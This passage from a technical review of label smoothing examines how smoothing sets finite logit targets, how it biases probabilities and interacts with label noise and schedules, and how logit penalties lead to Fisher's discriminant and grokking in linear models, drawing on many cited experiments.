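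Even then the smoothed gradient doesn't vanish. When the computed probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient becomes 1 − 0.9001, or about 0.1, its largest possible push towards smaller gaps. In the example above, the true gradient is zero because the logits are exactly on target, so rounding makes training aim for too small a gap. This error moves the logits away from collapse instead of freezing them there.

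A different rounding error affects the gradient close to the target, where the gradient is the difference between two nearly equal probabilities. Barron and colleagues studied this error in distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher network's probabilities. In their 32-bit example, student and teacher logits differed by about 10⁻⁷. Standard code made one gradient entry about a third of its correct size and gave another the wrong sign. Label smoothing involves the same subtraction, but the errors are only around 10⁻⁸. They probably matter only when the other gradients are just as small, as can happen late in training on a full batch.

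Barron and colleagues also remove softmax collapse without changing the labels. The exact one-hot gradient on the correct logit is −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Standard code computes it as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which loses e^(−m) to rounding when m is large. Their code computes the first expression directly, so the gradient stays accurate up to a margin of about 88, where it becomes too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store.

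A network trained without weight decay on the task a² + b² modulo 97 reached 61% test accuracy with the standard code, then fell to 23% when the margin hit the 32-bit threshold and the loss spiked. With the corrected code, test accuracy kept rising to 85%, but the margins also kept growing. Accurate arithmetic keeps the gradient nonzero while the margins grow, whereas label smoothing removes the reason for them to grow.

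### Measured logit gaps

Fu and colleagues studied whether smoothing protects image classifiers against small malicious changes to the input, and listed the approximate range of the logits at different smoothing strengths. They don't name the dataset for these ranges, but most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the last column below is the target gap calculated for ten classes.

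| α | Range of logits (Fu and colleagues) | Width of range | Target gap, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 to 15 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 | 4.51 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 to 3.5 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

If the wrong logits cluster near one value and the correct logits near another, the width of the logit range should be close to the target gap. At every positive smoothing strength, the width is 3% to 12% larger than the gap. Without smoothing, the width is 20, enough for an example with logits at both ends to pass the 32-bit threshold. The ranges are rounded and don't show how many logits are near the ends, but the agreement over nine smoothing strengths is hard to explain by chance.

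He and colleagues made the best-known measurement on a larger task in 2018. They trained ResNet-50-D, a modified ResNet-50, on ImageNet twice, once with α = 0.1 and once without smoothing. For each validation image, they subtracted the average of the other 999 logits from the largest logit. With smoothing, these gaps centred on the predicted 9.1 and had fewer extreme values than without it.

This is good evidence that the typical gap is close to the formula's value, even on images outside the training set. It is weaker evidence about individual gaps, because an average over 999 classes can hide one wrong logit that is close to the largest. If one wrong logit is 2 below the largest and the others are 9.1 below, the average gap is still about 9.1. The measurement also uses the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class, and a smoothed network of this type misclassifies about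 22% of the validation images.

Barron and colleagues more recently trained small networks without smoothing on addition modulo 31, using their corrected loss and strong weight decay. The margin levelled off near 18, close to log(1/ε) for Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸. When they varied ε, the margin levelled off at the new log(1/ε), and without weight decay it rose past that point. Weight decay can therefore also stop the growth, but with Adam's usual settings the margin levels off above the 32-bit threshold. Smoothing at α = 0.1 would put the target margin for this task at 2.2.

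### Why logits can still exceed the target

An example can exceed the target gap because training minimizes the average loss over all examples, which share one set of weights. If a few images have unusually strong features, weights that give most examples the target gap will give those few a larger one.

Smoothing also corrects overshoot only weakly. With ten classes and α = 0.1, each extra unit of gap far beyond the target adds 0.09 to the loss, while each unit of shortfall far below it adds 0.91. An example at a gap of 20 has a loss only 1.3 higher than one exactly on target. If shrinking its logits would push other examples well below their targets, the average loss is lower when the large gap remains.

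Beck and colleagues trained a linear classifier on random Gaussian data with a penalty on the squared logits. The training logits gathered around the finite target but kept some spread, since a single weight vector generally can't give every example the same logit. The squared penalty pulls harder on larger logits, while label smoothing's pull levels off, so label smoothing may hold outliers less tightly than their plots suggest.

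The label smoothing penalty always pushes down the correct class's logit. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) gives the penalty's gradient on the largest logit as α(1 − 1/K) when the prediction is right and −α/K when it is wrong, so on misclassified examples the penalty slightly raises the wrong logit that is already largest.

The loss sets no target for the logits on new inputs. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the test logits clustered more loosely than the training logits because the classifier had partly fit the noise in its training data. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive constant multiplies every logit by the same constant. An image with a logit gap of 4.5 would therefore have a gap of 9 at twice the brightness, however strongly the training labels were smoothed.

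Smoothing often limits the logits on inputs away from the training data, as the ImageNet measurement suggests. Struppek and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate three groups of points in a plane. With one-hot labels, the network was highly confident over most of the plane, even far from any training point, but with α = 0.05 it was highly confident only near the training points.

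## What does smoothing keep a model from fitting?

A model that reaches the target gap on every training example classifies all of them correctly, but its loss is above zero and its probabilities differ from the true ones even with unlimited data. "Underfitting" can mean poor accuracy, high loss or inaccurate probabilities, and smoothing affects each differently.

### Training accuracy and the loss floor

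At the target gap, the correct class's probability is higher than each wrong class's by 1 − α, so at any α below 1 a model can match its smoothed targets and still reach 100% training accuracy. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in Müller and colleagues' distillation experiments on CIFAR-10. But fitting the training set doesn't guarantee generalization, and Prieto and colleagues' smoothed network fell short of generalizing on modular addition.

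The loss can't reach zero. With ten classes and α = 0.1, its floor of 0.50 is the entropy of the smoothed target:

$$-0.91\log 0.91 \;-\; 9 \times 0.01\log 0.01 \;=\; 0.086 + 0.414 \;=\; 0.500$$

Most of this floor comes from the nine wrong classes. The one-hot loss at the same point is −log 0.91, or 0.094.

With a thousand classes the floor is twice as high as with ten, but the one-hot loss at the floor is almost the same, at 0.105. Label relaxation, a variant of smoothing, removes the floor by giving zero loss to any prediction that puts enough probability on the correct class.

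### Biased probabilities

An input doesn't always determine its label. Suppose a dataset contains many copies of one blurry picture, and 70% have the label cat, 20% dog and 10% horse. A model has to give the same output for every copy. With one-hot labels, the average loss is lowest when the output equals these proportions. With smoothed labels, it is lowest when the output equals the average smoothed target. If p(x) is the true probability of a class given the input x, the model learns

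$$\hat{p}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

For the blurry picture and α = 0.1, this gives 0.663 for cat, 0.213 for dog and 0.123 for horse. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that the most probable class stays the same for any α below 1. The whole ranking also stays the same, because the formula multiplies every probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant. A flexible enough model with enough data will therefore make the same decisions with smoothing as without it.

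The error in each probability is α(1/K − p). It is zero for a class whose true probability is 1/K and largest for a class that is certain. More data doesn't reduce it, but solving the formula for p does:

$$p(x) = \frac{\hat{p}(x) - \alpha/K}{1-\alpha}$$

For cat this is (0.663 − 0.033)/0.9, which is 0.7 again. The correction's accuracy depends on how closely the model fits its smoothed targets. If a ten-class model with α = 0.1 overshoots its target by giving a class 0.98, the corrected value is 1.08, which is not a probability.

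Corrected values outside the range from 0 to 1 are common. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and applied the correction to its outputs. At least one corrected value fell outside the range for 81% of the test images at α = 0.2 and for 96% at α = 0.8. The excess was small on average, about 0.003 at α = 0.2 by their measure. When an image's label is unambiguous, the target for every wrong class is α/K, the bottom of the valid range, so even slight scatter in the logits pushes some corrected values below zero.

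### When the model family is right and when it is wrong

Smoothing also changes how strongly each example affects the weights. To separate this effect from the bias, Yamasaki and Tanaka built a modified loss that smooths the model's probabilities in the same way as the labels before comparing the two. This loss is lowest when the model's unsmoothed probability for the correct class is 1, so it has no bias and no finite target for the logit gap.

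They first generated two-class data from a logistic model and fitted a model of the same form, so the fitted model could match the true one. In this setting, with large samples, ordinary logistic regression estimates the coefficients as precisely as any method can. When the classes overlapped heavily, the modified loss at α = 0.2 was 98% as efficient. When the classes were easier to tell apart, its efficiency fell to 78%, so it needed about 28% more data to estimate the coefficients equally well. At α = 0.8, its efficiency was 66%.

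A later experiment made the model family wrong by replacing 5% of the data with copies of a single point. When that point's label was very unlikely under the true model, a larger α tended to keep the coefficients closer to their original values and to lower the test error. This reduction in test error was larger than the increase in the earlier experiment, although each setting was run only once.

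The modified loss is robust to outliers because it is bounded. With two classes and α = 0.2, the loss on a confident mistake is at most 2.08, whereas in logistic regression it keeps growing with the logit. The loss with ordinary smoothing is also unbounded. At the same α, it grows by about 0.9 on a confident mistake for every extra unit of logit gap. The simulations are therefore weaker evidence for ordinary smoothing than the paper's title suggests.

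Their CIFAR-10 experiment compared the two versions directly, over 20 runs without weight decay. The test error with one-hot labels was 7.8%.

| α | Ordinary smoothing, test error | Modified loss, test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 0.4 | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.6 | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 7.4% |

The modified loss did better at every strength, even though it leaves the logits free to grow. This is evidence against the common view that smoothing improves accuracy by limiting the logits, at least on this dataset. All the error rates are somewhat too low, because each comes from the run's best epoch on the test set.

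### Better translations, worse probabilities

In English-to-German translation, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the BLEU score of the original Transformer, a model from 2017, but worsened its perplexity.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average one-hot loss per token. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the bias alone would multiply the probability of nearly every correct token by about 0.9, raising the perplexity from 4.67 to about 5.19. It rose only to 4.92, about half that increase, which suggests that, apart from the bias, the smoothed model predicted unseen text slightly better.

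Müller and colleagues trained one translation model on one-hot targets and another with label smoothing, then rescaled the logits of both by a range of temperatures. The one-hot model gave the reference translations a higher likelihood at every temperature. A temperature only multiplies the logits, so it can't undo the constant that smoothing adds to every probability. Rescaling raised the one-hot model's BLEU score slightly, but not to the level of the smoothed model. A model can have a better BLEU score and a worse likelihood because BLEU depends on which translation the search picks, not on that translation's probability.

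### Wrong labels in the training data

Smoothing seems a poor remedy for labels that are wrong rather than ambiguous, because on average it has the same effect as replacing some labels at random. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) proposes varying the smoothing strength across inputs to limit this distortion.

Loss correction, the usual remedy when the rates of label errors are known, uses those rates to work out what the loss would have been on clean labels. When the errors are spread evenly over the classes, one form of it subtracts a multiple of the average loss over all classes, whereas smoothing adds one.

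Even so, smoothing helped when Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and tested on clean images. With α = 0.1, the accuracy of a small ResNet rose from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6% at best, while a form of loss correction reached 73.4%.

On CIFAR-100, the network trained without smoothing gave 17.9% of the mislabeled training images their wrong label and 39.9% their true one. With α = 0.2, the figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Here smoothing did reduce training accuracy on the given labels, which was an improvement because some of those labels were wrong.

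Lukasik and colleagues suggest that smoothing works by shrinking the weights. In a linear model with squared error and centred data, smoothing multiplies all the weights by 1 − α. This uniform shrinkage changes no decisions, so it can't explain a gain in accuracy. In their logistic regression experiment, however, flipping 5% of the labels in one of two classes moved the boundary towards that class, and smoothing moved it back.

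Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that heavy label noise calls for a negative α. Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability e. The errors alone mix the true probabilities with the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 2e. Smoothing then leaves the true probabilities with a weight of (1 − α)(1 − 2e). If α* is the strength that works best on clean labels, the strength that restores the same weight is

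$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha^* - 2e}{1 - 2e}$$

With α* = 0.1, the best smoothing strength falls to zero when 5% of the labels are wrong and to −0.5 when 20% are. If α* is zero, negative smoothing at the best strength is the same as loss correction.

This calculation assumes that the model averages over many noisy labels for similar inputs. A large network that sees one label per image can memorize that label instead. This may be why ordinary smoothing helped in Lukasik and colleagues' experiments at a noise level where the formula favours a negative α.

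Wei and colleagues tested smoothing strengths from 0.8 down to −6 on CIFAR images. This table gives test accuracy with one-hot labels and with the best positive and best negative strengths, shown in brackets.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | One-hot | Best positive α | Best negative α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 91.4% | 93.1% (0.4) | 93.6% (−0.4) |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% (0.8) | 88.9% (−6) |
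| CIFAR-10, 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% (0.6) | 84.5% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% (0.4) | 77.4% (−6) |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% (0.4) | 58.4% (−4) |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% (0.4) | 46.5% (−6) |

Negative smoothing has a clear advantage once 40% or more of the labels are wrong, but the formula predicts its strength poorly. For ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the multi-class version gives −0.16 if α* = 0.1, far from −6. The comparison includes six negative strengths but only three positive ones, and omits the usual 0.1.

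A negative α also brings back unlimited logit growth. Wei and colleagues found that a negative α often led to poor solutions on CIFAR, so for both kinds of smoothing they report the better of two procedures: training directly, or continuing from a network that had already trained for a while. In most settings, both kinds of smoothing beat several methods designed for noisy labels, including a form of loss correction. The best method designed for noisy labels did much better than smoothing, reaching 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels.

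### Smoothing early and stopping

If smoothing helps early in training but biases the final solution, one remedy is to remove it partway through. *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) analyses this schedule. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. In their analysis, mixing in a uniform label can reduce this noise, but it also biases the estimate away from the gradient of the one-hot loss they want to minimize.

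They write δ for the error of gradients computed from the uniform label, relative to the error of those from one-hot labels. If δ is below 1, smoothing quickly brings the model near a solution, but then leaves it stuck at a distance that depends on δ. Switching back to one-hot labels removes this limit. In their theorem, smoothing first and then switching takes about δ times as many steps as training on one-hot labels throughout, and even fewer if δ is very small.

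The theorem sets the smoothing strength to 1/(1 + δ), which is above one half whenever δ is below 1. The experiments used smoothing strengths of 0.4 and 0.1, which are outside the range where the theorem gives an advantage, so their results are better read as separate, empirical evidence for the schedule.

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Stanford Dogs (photographs of 120 dog breeds), CUB-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species) and CIFAR-100. The last column gives the best result among several switching points.

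| Dataset | One-hot throughout | Smoothed throughout | Smoothed, then one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| CUB-2011 | 75.3% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the two-stage schedule, which drops smoothing partway through training, improves on constant smoothing by about as much as results vary between runs. The gain is larger on the dog and bird photographs, where constant smoothing gave lower top-5 accuracy than one-hot labels (92.7% against 93.1% for birds). The two-stage schedule raised top-5 accuracy on birds to as much as 94.4%, but dropping smoothing too early, after 20 of 90 epochs, did slightly worse than keeping it throughout.

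After the switch to hard labels, the logits again have no finite target. But the learning rate had already fallen at least tenfold by the best switching points, and logit gaps grow only logarithmically under gradient descent, so they probably grow little in the remaining epochs.

Other schedules soften the labels more, not less, as training proceeds. Zhou and colleagues raised α during training. *VISTA* (2026) shifts gradually from one-hot labels towards soft labels from the model's own earlier checkpoints. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, this did much better than using either kind of label throughout. Unlike a uniform distribution, those soft labels carry information about each image, so they become more useful as the model improves.

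### Alternating between the two kinds of label

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Training-based Label Smoothing Enhances Prompt Generalization*, alternate between training with and without label smoothing. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Prompt tuning freezes CLIP and learns only a few vectors, which replace the words "a photo of a" in each class description. They trained on 16 images per class from half the classes in a dataset, then tested on both those classes and the unseen ones.

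Averaged over 11 datasets, constant smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered accuracy on unseen classes from 63.2% to 62.3%. Alternating one epoch of one-hot labels with one epoch of smoothed labels raised it to 65.2%, and accuracy on the training classes fell by only 0.3 points. Adding the one-hot and smoothed losses at every step, which is the same as constant smoothing with α = 0.05, gave 63.5%. The alternation therefore seems to matter, not just the lower average smoothing strength.

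It isn't clear why. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothed labels clash with CLIP's original training, which used one-hot labels. They also prove a convergence bound for the alternating schedule that is better than the one for constant smoothing when uniform labels give noisier gradients than one-hot labels. But in that case, setting α = 0 in the same formula gives one-hot labels the best bound of all, so the formula can't explain why alternating did better than one-hot training.

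Replacing the uniform distribution with CLIP's own predictions for each image made a larger difference than alternating. Without alternation, this raised accuracy on unseen classes to 73.6% but lowered it on the training classes from 82.7% to 76.9%. Alternating these labels with one-hot labels kept accuracy on unseen classes at 73.6% and raised it on the training classes to 80.3%.

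## Which solution replaces the maximum-margin one?

A linear classifier for two classes gives each input x a score z = w·x, the logit gap between the classes. If we flip the sign of every input from the second class, a correct answer always has a positive z. With one-hot labels, each example's loss keeps falling as z rises, and Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data gradient descent turns w towards the maximum-margin solution. In their 2026 paper on logit regularization, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi worked out which solution replaces it when each example's loss is lowest at a finite score z*.

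Their loss is a weighted sum, (1 − α) times the one-hot loss plus α times a convex penalty f(z). With f(z) = ½ log(2 + 2 cosh z), the loss is two-class label smoothing, and the target logit z* is log((2 − α)/α), or 2.9 at α = 0.1. With f(z) = z², the target is much lower for the same α. At α = 0.2, it is 0.67, compared with 2.2 for label smoothing.

### Why a finite target gathers the logits

Under the one-hot loss, the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine where it goes. With label smoothing and a target of z = 2.9, an example at z = 8 has overshot, and its gradient pulls w in the opposite direction from that of an example at z = 1. Examples far from the boundary therefore affect the solution too.

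The total loss would reach its lower bound if every example had a score of exactly z*. One weight vector usually can't do that for thousands of examples, so training groups the scores as tightly around z* as it can. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi call this logit clustering. The maximum-margin solution makes the gap between the two classes as wide as possible, which depends only on the points nearest the boundary. Logit clustering instead makes the spread of all the points, projected onto w, small compared with their distance from zero.

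Each of the K classes has a target logit vector, with a high value for that class and equal low values for the others. These K targets are the corners of a regular simplex, which for three classes is an equilateral triangle. Training pushes the logits of all examples in a class toward that class's corner.

### Fisher's linear discriminant

Suppose the sign-flipped inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score z is then Gaussian too, with some mean m and standard deviation s. Write r for the ratio s/m. Doubling the weights doubles both m and s, so r depends only on the direction of w. With Y a standard normal variable,

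$$z = m\,(1 + rY), \qquad r = \frac{s}{m} = \frac{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}{w^\top \mu}$$

The proof separates the choice of direction from the choice of length. For a given direction, and therefore a given r, choose the length of w that makes the average loss smallest, and call that smallest loss Q(r). Writing ℓ for the loss of one example and m* for the mean score at the best length, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi show that

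$$\frac{dQ}{dr} = r\,(m^*)^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell''(z)\big]$$

The second derivative of a convex loss is never negative, so the right-hand side is positive and Q rises with r. This makes sense, because spreading the scores out symmetrically around the same mean can only raise the average of a convex function. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest r, whatever the convex loss. Minimizing r is a standard problem with the solution

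$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936 to find the combination of measurements that best separates groups. It multiplies the class mean by the inverse covariance, so noisier features get less weight.

For two independent features that both have mean 1, with standard deviations 0.5 and 1, Fisher's weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. They give r = 0.447, while equal weights give 0.559 and using only the cleaner feature gives 0.5. For Gaussian scores the accuracy is Φ(1/r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so minimizing r maximizes accuracy. The three classifiers have accuracies of 98.7%, 96.3% and 97.7%.

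With unlimited Gaussian data, one-hot training would also reach this direction. The one-hot loss is convex too, and because Gaussian classes overlap, the average loss along every useful direction is lowest at a finite weight length. On finite samples the two losses can lead to different directions, because a limited training set is often separable even when the underlying classes overlap. When it is separable, one-hot training keeps increasing the weights and moves towards the maximum-margin direction, while a finite target keeps the scores clustered.

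Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi prove that, for a finite sample, the solution is exactly Fisher's discriminant computed from the sample's own mean and covariance if the loss is quadratic, (z − a)², and there are more examples than dimensions. The average score is a/(1 + r²), below the target a, because a longer w would also widen the spread. With a = 3 and r = 0.5, the scores have mean 2.4 and standard deviation 1.2.

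### How α affects the direction and length of the weights

Changing the target of a quadratic loss from 2 to 6 triples the w that minimizes it, without changing its direction. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi illustrate this with three points in a plane, where the two solutions lie on the same line. When they add a penalty on negative scores, which makes the loss non-quadratic, the angle between the two solutions is moderate.

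Any smooth loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so once the scores cluster tightly, the form and strength of the penalty have little effect on the direction of w, and α mainly sets its length through the target. For Gaussian data, the direction doesn't depend on α even if the scores are widely spread, because Fisher's discriminant minimizes r for every convex loss.

Their simulations used 2,000 Gaussian examples in 200, 1,400 and 1,800 dimensions. The direction of w jumped as soon as α rose above zero and then stayed almost constant, while the length of w kept changing with α. In a two-dimensional test with few examples, the direction differed from its plateau value at very small α. With more examples, the plateau began at a much smaller α.

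The solution's direction depends more on whether α is zero than on how large α is. The abrupt change at zero describes the solution after unlimited training, though, and a very small α takes a very long time to have its effect.

### Seven hundred dimensions and a thousand examples

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi next study a model in which only one input coordinate carries information about the class. This signal coordinate is ±μ_f depending on the class, plus noise with standard deviation σ_f. Every other coordinate is pure noise, which they call orthogonal noise, with standard deviation σ_n. In the extreme case σ_f = 0, the signal coordinate determines the class without error.

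Suppose there are 700 coordinates, one of them the signal, and 1,000 training examples. With a finite target, an example's loss is lowest only if its score is exactly z*. Minimizing the loss on every example therefore means solving 1,000 equations in 700 unknown weights. Such a system usually has no solution, but this one does because the signal is noiseless. A weight of z*/μ_f on the signal coordinate and zero on everything else gives every example a score of z*. No other solution exists, because there are more equations than unknowns and the noise is random. The trained classifier therefore ignores the noise and gets every new example right.

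With one-hot labels, each example's score only has to be positive and preferably large, and the 699 noise coordinates can achieve that by themselves. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, used a 1962 theorem by J. G. Wendel to find the probability that N random points in d dimensions all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. It equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 1,000 examples and 699 noise coordinates, that means at most 698 heads in 999 tosses, which has a probability within 10⁻³⁶ of 1. The training set is therefore separable on noise alone, and the maximum-margin solution mixes some of that noise with the signal.

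The noise alone can no longer separate the classes once there are about twice as many examples as dimensions. It separates them 99.7% of the time with 1,300 examples, about half the time with 1,400, and less than 1% of the time with 1,500. When the noise cannot separate the classes, one-hot training also ends with perfect accuracy, because the weight on the signal grows without limit while the weights on the noise settle at finite values.

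A finite target therefore cuts the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy from about 1,400 to just over 700. With fewer than 700 examples, the equations have infinitely many solutions, and training ends at one that puts weight on noise. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi extend the result to several classes, provided that no class mean is a weighted average of the others, even if negative weights are allowed.

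How much one-hot training loses between 700 and 1,400 examples depends on the noise. The 2024 paper gives its limiting accuracy as Φ(1/(σM)), where σ is σ_n/μ_f and M is the largest margin that the noise coordinates can achieve by themselves. A standard formula for random points puts M at about 0.22σ for 700 dimensions and 1,000 examples, which gives these limits:

| Noise per coordinate, as a multiple of the signal | Limiting test accuracy, one-hot labels |
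|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9998% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 52% |

With a finite target, the limit is 100% in every row. If the noise in each coordinate is no larger than the signal, halving the threshold makes a difference of two or three errors per million. If the noise is ten times larger, halving the threshold determines whether the classifier learns anything useful.

The threshold at one example per dimension also appears with a squared loss, which, like a logit penalty, gives each example a finite target. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a noiseless signal among noisy features, using a model in which the weight on the signal is the product of two trainable weights. The model can generalize when there are more examples than noise features, but ends at chance when there are fewer.

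No method is perfectly accurate once the signal itself is noisy. If σ_f is half of μ_f, a classifier that uses only the signal coordinate gets 97.7% right. By the standard large-sample formula, a Fisher discriminant estimated from 1,000 examples in 700 dimensions gets about 84%, and it needs around 10,000 examples to reach 97%. With so few examples per dimension, training in the model of Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi fits chance patterns in the orthogonal noise that cancel part of the signal's noise on the training set. This is why the test scores in their simulations clustered more loosely than the training scores.

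### Grokking when the penalty is weak

The switch from the maximum-margin solution to the clustered one can happen late in training, which produces grokking in the test accuracy curve. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi trained on 2,000 examples in 1,400 dimensions, the same ratio as in the example above, with a noiseless signal ten times smaller than the noise. They ran gradient descent for 200,000 epochs at α = 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The classifier overfit without the penalty, but with it the classifier first fit the training data using the noise and generalized later. This delay grew without limit as α approached zero.

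While the scores are far below the target, the penalty is weak and the gradient is nearly the one-hot gradient, so w moves toward the maximum-margin solution. Near the target, the loss becomes flatter as α shrinks. For two-class label smoothing, the curvature at the minimum is (1 − α/2)(α/2), which is 0.0475 at α = 0.1 and 0.0005 at α = 0.001, so gradient descent moves about 95 times more slowly near the minimum at the smaller α. The small signal slows convergence further because its weight has to become large but gets small gradients.

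Grokking also occurs with one-hot labels in this model, but only close to two examples per dimension. In the 2024 paper, Beck and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples with noise five times the signal, and the delay before generalization was large only when there were slightly more than two examples per dimension. At that ratio the noise can almost separate the training set, so the weights on the noise quickly grow to a large but finite size. The weight on the signal grows only logarithmically and takes a long time to overtake them. The delay diverges as the number of examples per dimension approaches two from above and the noise grows. Adding a logit penalty moves the threshold to one example per dimension and makes grokking possible across the whole range between one and two.

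A finite target can produce a delay even when nothing is weakly regularized. Gning and Dohmatob found that the noise weights in their model adjust quickly while the weight on the signal grows slowly. When there are somewhat more examples than noise features, the time to reach a given test accuracy is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon\,(1 - d/n)}$$

where ε is the size of the signal relative to the noise, d the number of noise features and n the number of examples. A signal half as strong doubles the wait, and so does halving the distance to the threshold. In experiments with 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, this formula matched the observed times. Their model grokked without weight decay, and a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to keep it from ever reaching 95% test accuracy, because decay also shrinks the weight on the weak signal.

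Accuracy can rise abruptly even when the classifier changes gradually. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) showed in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* that linear regression on Gaussian inputs can grok, and they argue that the sharp rise can be an artifact of the accuracy measure. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score. As w turns smoothly from noise towards signal, the scores drift steadily to the correct side, but accuracy can stay near chance for a long time and then climb quickly. This explains the shape of the curve in linear models, but it does not show whether networks that learn modular arithmetic also change gradually.

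### When a logit penalty helps

With a finite target and more examples than dimensions, the final accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the orthogonal noise. If σ_n triples, dividing the weights on the noise coordinates by three gives every training example the same score as before, so the loss is the same and the rescaled weights are still the best ones. New examples also get the same scores, even though the angle between w and the signal changes.

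The rescaling argument doesn't apply to one-hot training on separable data, because the loss has no minimum there. The maximum-margin solution is the separating w with the smallest length for a given margin, and tripling the noise changes which w that is. Larger noise coordinates can add the same margin with smaller weights, so the solution relies on them more as they grow. If the training data can't be separated, the one-hot loss has a minimum at a finite w, and the rescaling argument applies.

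Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi used this contrast to map where a penalty helps. They fixed 1,400 dimensions and 2,000 examples, set α = 0.4 and varied σ_n from 0.1 to 6 with a signal of size 1. At each level of noise in the signal, accuracy with the penalty stays constant as σ_n rises, while one-hot accuracy falls towards 50%. The penalty therefore helps only above the σ_n at which the two accuracies are equal, and one-hot training is better below it.

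The penalty can hurt because logit clustering does not penalize large weights. When the orthogonal noise is small, using it takes large weights, and the maximum-margin solution uses no more of it than necessary. Logit clustering uses weights of any size to cancel the noise in the signal on the training set, and those weights then add noise to the test scores. Which features count as signal and which as noise depends on the task, and a penalty that evens out the scores can also make a classifier rely on a feature that is only spuriously correlated with the label in the training data.

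A second map covers 800 dimensions and 2,000 examples. Here the noise alone can't separate the classes, and the accuracy of one-hot training levels off above 50% no matter how large σ_n gets. The region where the penalty helps therefore has a different shape. Both maps describe Gaussian noise and unlimited training, so their exact boundaries won't carry over to a real dataset.

### Frozen ResNet-18 features

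To check the predictions on real images, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi passed CIFAR-10 images through a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and kept the 512 numbers it computes just before its last layer. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 of these feature vectors, 100 per class, and tested it on 9,000 others. The penalty was the sum of the squared logits.

They first measured how features vary within a class, using planes and cats. The spread along the line between the two class means differed clearly from the spread in the other directions, and both were larger for corrupted images. This supports giving the signal and the orthogonal noise separate sizes in the model.

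Test accuracy jumped as α rose from zero and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. At the smallest values of α it was still below that level, which they attribute to the features not being Gaussian. This is the more informative of their two tests, because real features could easily have made the best direction depend on α.

In the other test, they stretched the features in the 503 directions orthogonal to the class means and trained a new classifier each time. One-hot accuracy fell substantially, while the classifier with the penalty was more robust. The rescaling argument already guarantees this robustness for any features, as long as there are more examples than dimensions and training reaches the minimum. The test therefore checks that training got close enough to the minimum and shows how sensitive one-hot training is to the stretching, but it gives little evidence about whether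 real features resemble the signal-plus-noise model.

### From squared logits to label smoothing

Nearly all of these experiments penalize squared logits. The sample threshold and the insensitivity to orthogonal noise also hold for two-class label smoothing, because they need only a strictly convex loss with a finite minimum for each example. With more than two classes, the solution is unique only up to a common shift of the logits, which changes no prediction.

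The claim that the direction of w barely depends on α is less certain for label smoothing. It holds for any convex loss if the data are Gaussian, but for other data it requires the loss to be close to a parabola over the range of the scores. With the squared penalty at α = 0.2, the curvature stays between 0.4 and 0.6 everywhere, so the loss is close to a parabola. With two-class label smoothing at α = 0.1, the curvature is 0.048 at the target, 0.110 one unit below it and 0.019 one unit above. Examples that score below the target therefore count for much more than examples that score above it, unless the scores lie well within one unit of the target. A cluster with r = 0.5 around a target of 2.9 is too wide to meet that condition. Repeating the ResNet-18 test with label smoothing and a range of α would show how much this matters.

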